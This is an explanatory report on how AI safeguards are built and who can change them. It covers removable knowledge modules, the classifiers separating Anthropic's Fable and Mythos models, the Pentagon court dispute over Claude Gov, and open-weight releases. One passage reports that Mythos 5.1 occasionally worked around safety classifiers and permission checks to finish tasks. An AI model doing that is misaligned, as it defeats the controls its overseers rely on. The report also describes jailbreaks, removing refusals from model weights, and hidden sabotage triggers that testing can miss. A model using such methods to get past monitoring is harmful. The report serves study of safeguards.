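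How well the full model learns a capability also trades off against how completely it can be removed. With the strictest masking, Shilov and colleagues' full model learned biology badly, with a compute penalty of 85%. Looser masking reduced this to 30%, but the penalty after deletion also fell, from 99% to 88%, so the reduced model kept more biology. Roland and colleagues made a similar compromise in their 800-million-weight model by letting the shared weights also learn from about half the batches of specialised text.

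Someone who downloads only the reduced version can't turn the removed module back on. They would have to teach the model the missing subject, as with the models in *Deep Ignorance*, or supply the material in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be as vulnerable to material in the prompt as models trained on filtered data. If the developer publishes the full version, anyone who downloads it also gets the module and can use it.

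It is uncertain how much retraining the reduced versions can withstand. Roland and colleagues tested theirs with only about half a million tokens per subject, and they say an attacker with much more data or computation should expect to recover part of the ability.

### Leaks, entangled skills and scale

Some dangerous knowledge always reaches the shared weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in models trained on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. One test left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After deletion, the model retained roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

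These figures are encouraging, but the researchers chose the unlabelled stories at random. A real classifier's mistakes would be less random, and it might consistently miss dangerous material that uses unusual wording or comes from an unexpected field. If none of the labelled examples resemble the material it misses, absorption may work less well. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as an open question.

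Separating entangled skills is a harder problem because better labels would not solve it. In Jin and colleagues' biology experiments, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of a general knowledge test but accounted for 57% to 75% of the lost marks. Removing dangerous biology knowledge this way also removes some ordinary medical knowledge.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the effect of entanglement more directly. They trained six models on the same Wikipedia text but varied the share of training that used selective gradient masking, which changed how much biology was separated from other subjects. They then applied three unlearning methods without deleting the reserved block. Under two of the methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much general performance as the least separated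 one for the same amount of forgetting. The benefit was smaller under the third.

So training can reduce entanglement, at least between biology and the other subjects in an encyclopaedia. Separating vaccine design from weapon design would be much harder. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

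A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge or learn it from a long prompt. When a reader raised this, Roland and colleagues replied that removal still makes misuse harder, and that the developer of a closed model can monitor prompts for dangerous material. Such monitoring doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't see the prompts given to a private copy.

Nobody has shown that these methods work in a leading company's largest models. Most of the experiments that trained models from scratch measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to whether they could help someone carry out a dangerous project. Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation between their modules. Anthropic, which collaborated on that research, has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure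 it ever will.

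## Deployed systems: classifiers around the model

Anthropic has not built removable modules into Claude, but it offers one version of its most capable model, Claude Mythos, to vetted users and another, Claude Fable, to everyone else. The two share their weights but differ in the classifiers around them, so comparing them is a natural experiment that holds most other things constant. If Fable consistently blocks a kind of request that Mythos answers, the reason must lie outside the weights.

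### One model under two names

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, because it didn't yet have safeguards strong enough for a public release. On June 9, it released Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that this was less than three months later. Fable 5 was at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests, so the release depended on new safeguards rather than a weaker model.

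Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user. Flagged requests from developers' own software are blocked by default, but developers can choose the same fallback. In early data, the classifiers intervened in less than 5% of sessions. Anthropic says Fable performs effectively the same as Mythos in the other sessions.

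Anthropic can lift the restrictions one area at a time. Its security partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity restrictions. A planned programme for biologists would lift the biology and chemistry restrictions but keep the cybersecurity ones.

One hacking test indicates roughly how much capability the classifiers block. Starting from known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. Anthropic reports no separate score for Fable, reasoning that it can do no better than Opus 4.8 because the classifiers send this kind of work to that model. On another test, ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. A classifier probably can't detect an attack until some of the work has been done, so the stronger model carries out the early steps.

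Anthropic has kept this arrangement through two updates, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 on November 9. Organisations can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for life sciences and one for cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the more permissive safeguards as the only difference between the two models.

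### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

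Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) highlights the same figure, which applies only to that technique and doesn't measure Fable's safety in general. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often.

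Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company also says the technique worked only on requests in a "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which the classifiers block as a precaution.

To illustrate such a margin with invented numbers, suppose each request has a true danger score from 0 to 100, and those above 70 are dangerous. The classifier blocks everything that appears to score above 40. A jailbreak that makes requests look 20 points safer gets a request that scores 55 through, because it now looks like a 35, but one that scores 80 looks like a 60 and is still blocked. The drawback is that the classifier also blocks honest users' requests that score between 40 and 70.

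This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company whose product was restricted. Anthropic reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

### How fast Anthropic changed the safeguards

Anthropic made three substantial changes to Fable 5's safeguards in its first two months:

| Change | Approximate time | Effect on users |
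|---|---|---|
| A visible fallback instead of hidden limits on help with frontier AI development | One day | Users know when a weaker model answers |
| A new cybersecurity classifier | Less than three weeks | More blocks on harmless coding requests |
| A new biology classifier | Several weeks | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |

The hidden limits are the early safeguard described in the first section, which could steer the model, among other things. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected to the secrecy more than to the limits themselves. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic relented late the day after the release.

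These examples are good evidence that a company can change an external safeguard on a hosted model within weeks, and sometimes within a day, without training a new model. Every user gets the change at once. The 18 days of export controls are only a rough guide to how long the technical work took, because they also included negotiations and government testing. Building the safeguards took longer. Anthropic had worked on them for months, and in the last month before the launch it doubled the project's staff by moving people from other teams.

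Fast changes can also confuse users. paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that many people thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned in July. An outside testing company found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### What stays in the weights

The June events don't show that all of Fable's safeguards are in its classifiers. Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and Mythos, having the same weights, has the same training. Anthropic's tests involve three versions of the model:

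| Version | Trained to refuse | Cybersecurity restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only, for internal and contracted testing | No | No |
| Mythos 5, as given to security partners | Yes | No |
| Fable 5 | Yes | Yes |

Comparing Fable with Mythos measures what the classifiers add to a model that already refuses some requests. Measuring the effect of refusal training requires comparing Mythos with the helpful-only version, which has different weights.

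Trained refusals and the system prompt both still had an effect in Mythos 5.1, which lacks Fable's extra classifiers and which Anthropic describes in one passage as having "no safeguards". In Anthropic's results, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than those models, but the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved its responses.

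Even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing, or performed below its ability, on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions about the model's abilities. Some of this caution may come from pretraining, as it did in the pretrained models that Kissane and colleagues tested.

### How Anthropic trains a classifier

Fable's classifiers build on a method that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The method starts with a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. This list, called a constitution, is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's character. A rule might allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas.

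A language model then writes many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and replies. The researchers translate them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise forbidden content even when it is disguised. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack a prototype. In an estimated 3,000 hours of trying, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most or all forbidden requests. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was too expensive to run.

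The researchers then tested a more practical version on 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without classifiers, the model's own training stopped only 14% of the attempts. Adding classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to refusal training, because the test included attacks already known to work well against trained refusals, but it still shows that a separate layer can block many attacks that the model's training misses.

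In a public challenge to break the improved version in February 2025, four people got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

A reply can look innocent when a classifier reads it without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a classifier to read both together. This made the system harder to fool but more expensive, so they put a cheap check in front of it. The cheap check screens everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges. If it costs $c_1$ per exchange, the thorough check costs $c_2$, and a share $f$ of exchanges go on to the thorough check, the average cost is

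$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

Suppose the first check adds 0.1% to the compute needed to run the model and the thorough one adds 40%. If 2% of exchanges go on to the thorough check, the average extra compute is 0.1% + 0.02 × 40%, or 0.9%. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm usually just sends the exchange to the thorough check.

The complete system needed about one-fortieth as much computing as running the new classifier on everything. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and more than 1,700 hours of attacks did not produce a universal jailbreak. The computing the method needed fell sharply between the two papers without an obvious loss of protection, although the two sets of attacks differed.

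### Classifiers that read activations

The cheap check can be a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of its text. A simple probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is an activation, $w$ is a direction the probe has learned, $b$ is a fixed number, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. With the toy numbers from the section on refusal directions, $w$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $x$ = (2, 1), so $w\cdot x$ is 2. If $b$ is −1, the total is 1 and the probability is about 73%. Arditi and colleagues measured the amount of an activation along a direction in the same way, but then deleted it. A probe leaves the activation alone.

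A probe screens all of Fable's traffic for cybersecurity, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. Whether the exchange is blocked depends on both verdicts. To train the second classifier, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges, added imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, and then repeatedly added new attacks from automated systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

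A probe is hard to classify as inside or outside the model. Like any other classifier, it has its own weights, separate from the model's, and Anthropic can turn it off without retraining anything. But it works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. When Anthropic put Fable-style protection on Opus 4.8 for a public contest, it could reuse the text classifier but had to train a new probe. Retraining a model may therefore accidentally weaken its probe, since the same subject could now produce different activations.

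A probe also depends on what the model represents. Earlier studies found that monitors based on a model's internal representation of harm do worst on the harmful requests the model fails to refuse. Anthropic's design may partly avoid this problem, because the subject of a request is probably easier to read from activations than the intent behind it. In version 5.1, the probe is meant to detect traffic related to cybersecurity, whether harmful or not, and the second classifier helps assess the harm.

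The hidden safeguard from launch week intervened more directly in the model's computation than a probe does, because steering changes the activations that a probe only reads. Yet Anthropic could remove it in a day, so how deeply a safeguard reaches into the computation is a poor guide to how hard it is for the developer to change.

### How well the classifiers resist attack

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic announced that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours attacking its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Most of that effort went into a public contest in which participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. About 100,000 attempts produced two successes, both on simpler tasks. A private contest on Fable drew only 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or go back a step after being blocked, but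 real attackers might be able to do both.

Anthropic's own automated attacker could backtrack and had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task. With each model's usual safeguards in place, it succeeded on 5% of tasks with Fable 5, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. The models differ in other ways, but Fable 5 has the strongest underlying hacking skills of the three, so its low rate is good evidence that its safeguards work.

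The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get a complete one. These were interim results from a short test, and the institute was still working on the jailbreak when Fable launched.

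For version 5.1, the company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete exploit from Fable alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, but one was permitted defensive work, and the other ten consisted of requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. A rule about single requests can't easily stop someone from combining the answers. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

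paddo adds that every successful break in Anthropic's tests of version 5.1 ran on the fallback model. The choice of fallback is therefore part of the safeguard. Fable 5.1 still sends flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, although the newer Opus 5 was available. The older model may be the safer choice, because Opus 5 wrote full exploits in 52.4% of attempts on the Firefox test.

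The model itself might also get around a classifier. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task. Together with some related misconduct, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

### The cost of false alarms

Malicious users are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless people. If 100 sessions in a million are malicious, a classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 4% of the rest will flag 99 malicious sessions and 39,996 harmless ones. About one flagged session in 400 is then malicious. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model inconveniences harmless users less than refusing the requests would.

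The rate of false alarms depends heavily on how broadly a company restricts topics. The classifiers in the 2026 paper refused 0.05% of traffic, while Fable 5's intervened in up to 5% of sessions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a session can contain many requests, but Anthropic also deliberately made Fable's restrictions much broader, covering most of biology and chemistry at launch. Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though Fable answered it normally a day later.

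Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a more thorough repair. The company rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Fable could now help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Better training can't fully prevent the classifier from flagging legitimate work, because some beneficial research looks the same as harmful research. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

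Since version 5.1, Anthropic has allowed Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where the same search is more often an attacker's technique. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive security work than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5 does.

Comparing scores under the two names also directly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1. According to paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that were triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Chance can change such scores a little, but a difference in the weights can't explain the gap.

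### Testing with safeguards off

Developers and governments often switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do. Anthropic did this when it measured Mythos 5's hacking skills. It also gave early versions of the model to the UK AI Security Institute, which tested them on simulated networks. On one that resembled a small company with weak security, Mythos 5 completed the attack in six of ten attempts. On a similar network with some basic defences, it reached step 21 of 23, and no other model had got further. It made only limited progress against a simulated industrial control system. All three were easier targets than many real ones, because nobody was actively defending them and the institute gave the model a starting point.

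"Safeguards off" can mean that a developer disabled its classifiers, supplied a version of the model with less refusal training, or did both. Only the first option leaves the weights unchanged. The institute's results don't show what an ordinary user of Fable could do, because Fable's classifiers pass this kind of work to Opus 4.8.

A test without safeguards gives some idea of what a thief could obtain. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of using Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Stolen weights would still contain the trained refusals, but the thief could run the model without the classifiers, as anyone can with a model released for download.

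## Contracts, courts and open releases: who can change a safeguard

Anthropic can adjust Fable's classifiers quickly because it runs the service. It has much less control over the copies of Claude that the US military uses on classified networks. A dispute over the terms for those copies went to court in 2026, and the filings contain unusually detailed evidence about what a developer can change after delivery.

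### Two limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive explains the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supports foreign intelligence work and partially autonomous weapons, but argues that current AI isn't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He objects to surveillance of Americans because the government can legally buy records of their movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract term that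 allowed every lawful use would therefore allow this surveillance.

The Pentagon held that the government decides how to fight wars and that no supplier should have a veto over lawful operations. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered that the company be labeled a supply chain risk.

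### What "removing the safeguards" meant

Amodei described the Pentagon's demand as one to "remove safeguards". That phrase could have meant deleting a contract term, turning off a classifier or retraining the model, but the court records point clearly to the contract term.

In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the policy covering the Pentagon's work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce it with software and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The two sides spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language.

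The Pentagon's version of Claude had no classifier that Anthropic could turn off, so a classifier setting was not at issue. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

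Anthropic had also already trained Claude Gov differently from its commercial models. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that Claude Gov models handle classified material better than the commercial versions, which may refuse to work with it. At least some of the difference must therefore be in the weights. Anthropic kept some alignment training in Claude Gov, so it didn't remove every trained safeguard.

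A government customer might want a different model because the commercial one refuses some of its prompts, as happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with Claude in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. This was a problem with the model's behaviour, whereas the Pentagon dispute was about what the Pentagon could agree to do with a model it already liked.

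Changing the contract would not have changed the model's weights. If Claude Gov refused to help with a surveillance task under the old terms, it would presumably have refused under the new ones too. The old terms also could not have stopped the model if it complied, and Anthropic might never have found out.

Terms of use can't block a prompt, but they could still matter a great deal. They are probably a stronger safeguard against a known institution than against an anonymous attacker, who may not care about breaking a contract. A government department, for example, has lawyers and auditors and continues to need the supplier's new models.

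### No remote kill switch

The Pentagon justified the label in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations.

Anthropic replied in its April filing that it has "no back door or remote kill switch". Once Claude runs on a classified system, Anthropic's staff can't log in to change the model or shut it down. They can't see the Pentagon's prompts either. The model's weights are static, and the company can't send a small update as it might for ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before putting it into use.

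The California court found that the government had not rebutted this evidence. The government's argument also changed. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude before or during an operation. A second declaration a week later dropped this claim and focused on updates. Government lawyers later wrote that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

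The argument about updates is much stronger. Anthropic acknowledges that it can influence its models before deployment, when a developer can do a lot to shape them. The government argued that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into the next version, or deliver a "poisoned" model. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court.

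In Baines and colleagues' experiment with imaginary trade routes, a small change to the training examples altered the model's behavior much more than its statements about its principles, which makes this concern credible.

Testing its behaviour would help, but rare faults are hard to find. If a model misbehaves on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that $n$ random test prompts will reveal the fault is

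$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose the fault appears on one prompt in 100,000. A test with 10,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of finding it, and raising that to 95% would take about 300,000 prompts. Testers can improve the odds by concentrating on military tasks, but a saboteur could choose a trigger they are unlikely to try.

But this risk applies to every developer. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon controls when it installs a new version, so it could keep the old one while it tests the replacement, though this would delay any improvements.

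The new contract term also would not have reduced the risk. Anthropic points out that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of arguing about them in public. In the California case, the government's lawyers said the concern about hidden changes existed regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights.

The government's case that Anthropic in particular was a risk therefore depended on whether it could trust the company. The government cited Anthropic's public criticism and an executive's question about Claude's use in one operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

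The most substantial complaint was about a December 2025 meeting where, according to Michael, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to request an exception to one of the two limits. A commander could reasonably object to needing a company's permission during an operation. But the veto would have been only contractual, because Claude would have kept running whatever Anthropic answered. Anthropic denies asking for a role in operational decisions and says it proposed contract language ruling one out.

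### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon applied the label under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Both laws cover the risk that someone will sabotage a system or maliciously add unwanted functions to it. One also covers attempts to "otherwise subvert" a system, while the other uses the arguably broader phrase "otherwise manipulate".

On August 27, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. It also found that the first law was aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. The court doubted the government's explanation partly because, the day after the Pentagon finalised the label, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

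The federal appeals court in Washington, which was reviewing the label under the second law, reached the opposite result. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges stressed how unpredictable AI is. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box". *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reviewed its decision in June and kept the label.

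On September 25, the court upheld the label by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk that the law covers. Krumins and Ligon (2026) write in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the court considered weighing the risks of a new technology to be part of the Secretary's job.

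The judges in Washington were therefore much more willing than the California court to let the government act on uncertainty about a model. Their ruling concerned a separate label, so it did not cancel the California one. But the Pentagon can rely on the Washington ruling to keep Claude out of its systems, and even the California ruling left it free to choose another supplier.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), Morse expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

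The two courts were deciding what the government may do to a company that refuses to change a contract, and neither ordered anyone to alter Claude. The answer affects how much pressure a customer can put on a developer over its safeguards.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of Trump's order. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and relied more heavily on controls it operates itself.

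OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only service. OpenAI keeps full control of the "safety stack" around the model and can update its classifiers. It won't supply models that have their guardrails turned off or that lack safety training. Some OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government on the system.

The contract also sets limits, but these largely follow existing law and policy. For example, the Pentagon may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or its own policy requires human control. OpenAI says later changes to those rules won't loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand now. The wording it published gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons but not for department policy, so OpenAI's reading is open to question.

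Three days after reaching the agreement, the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including with commercially purchased data. The ban covers the example that worried Amodei. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract. OpenAI's amendment took three days, while the argument with Anthropic lasted months, which suggests that a contractual safeguard can change almost immediately but is very hard to change unless both sides want to.

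OpenAI also argues that keeping its model in the cloud prevents it from powering fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model running on the device itself. This does rule out some weapons, but a drone with a reliable connection could in principle take instructions from a distant model. Preventing that use still depends on the classifiers and the contract.

These arrangements, along with a public release of the weights, leave different people able to make each change:

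| Change | Claude Gov on classified networks | OpenAI's agreement | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Anthropic, but the Pentagon decides whether to install the new version | OpenAI | Anyone with the skill and computing power |
| Adjust classifiers | Not Anthropic, once the model is deployed | OpenAI | Whoever runs the copy |
| Rewrite the terms | Both sides, by agreement | Both sides, by agreement | The developer, for later releases |
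| Withdraw the model | The Pentagon; Anthropic can't do so remotely | Either side can stop, and OpenAI can terminate if the Pentagon breaks the terms | Nobody can recall existing copies |

OpenAI says the Pentagon gave it more technical control than Anthropic had. A new classifier could block a kind of request that worked the day before, which is close to the interference Michael feared from Anthropic. This supports the California court's view that the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic was not mainly technical. The Pentagon might answer that it can accept such control from a company that has agreed to let it use its models for all lawful purposes.

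OpenAI's classifiers could wrongly block legitimate military work, as Fable's have blocked harmless coding and biology. Claude Gov's monitor can't wrongly block work, but it also can't stop a use that the contract forbids. Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its word, while OpenAI says its system lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits.

### When anyone can download the weights

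A developer gives up more control by publishing a model's weights than under either military arrangement. Users decide whether to run any classifier released with the model, so only what is in the weights is certain to come with the file, including trained refusals and any gaps in knowledge left by data filtering.

Those refusals are hard to protect, because anyone with the weights can delete a refusal direction or train the model further. The newsletter Transformer reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face, a website where people share models, hosted more than 6,500 modified models in July. People can download these copies without knowing how to alter a model themselves.

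The number measures how many modified models are available, but not how many people use them, what they use them for, or how much harm they cause. One original model can also have many modified versions. Still, a figure in the thousands means that a developer should expect altered copies of a popular open model to circulate, and should judge the risk of release on that basis.

A developer also can't take a release back. It can publish a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, but this doesn't affect files that people have already saved. Suppose a million people have downloaded a model with a serious flaw, and 95% of them switch to the corrected version. That leaves 50,000 old copies, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw has a good reason to keep one.

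The export controls of June 2026 made Fable and Mythos unavailable because Anthropic could suspend access to both models. An order to the developer of an open model could stop downloads from its own website, but it would not disable the copies already on other people's computers. A licence can forbid harmful uses, and a court might enforce it against a known company, but the developer usually can't see what an anonymous user does.

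### The case for open release

People can use open weights to strengthen safeguards as well as remove them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues used open models in their work on safety across languages, as did Dashtbani and Dmitrienko in theirs on making refusals harder to remove. Outsiders could not have done this work on a closed model without its developer's help. Most public knowledge about where refusals sit in a model also comes from open models.

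Open weights also make users less dependent on the developer. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. It can test one version thoroughly and keep using it, knowing that nobody will change a classifier or withdraw the service. The Pentagon's complaint about suppliers that can alter or withhold important technology is partly an argument for giving customers their own copies. Those customers would still have to worry about what the developer trained into the model before release.

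Developers can argue that a release adds little risk if similar models are already available. Thinking Machines made this argument for Inkling, and sensibly tested a fine-tuned version instead of assuming that the refusals would survive. But several releases that each add a little risk could together add a lot, and comparing each one with the models already available would miss this.

The case for open release is therefore strongest when a model would not be very dangerous even with its refusals removed. It is much weaker for a model with hacking skills like Mythos's, since the developer could not add Fable's classifiers to copies people had already downloaded. When the danger is uncertain, a developer can offer the model as a hosted service first, learn how people misuse it, and publish the weights later.
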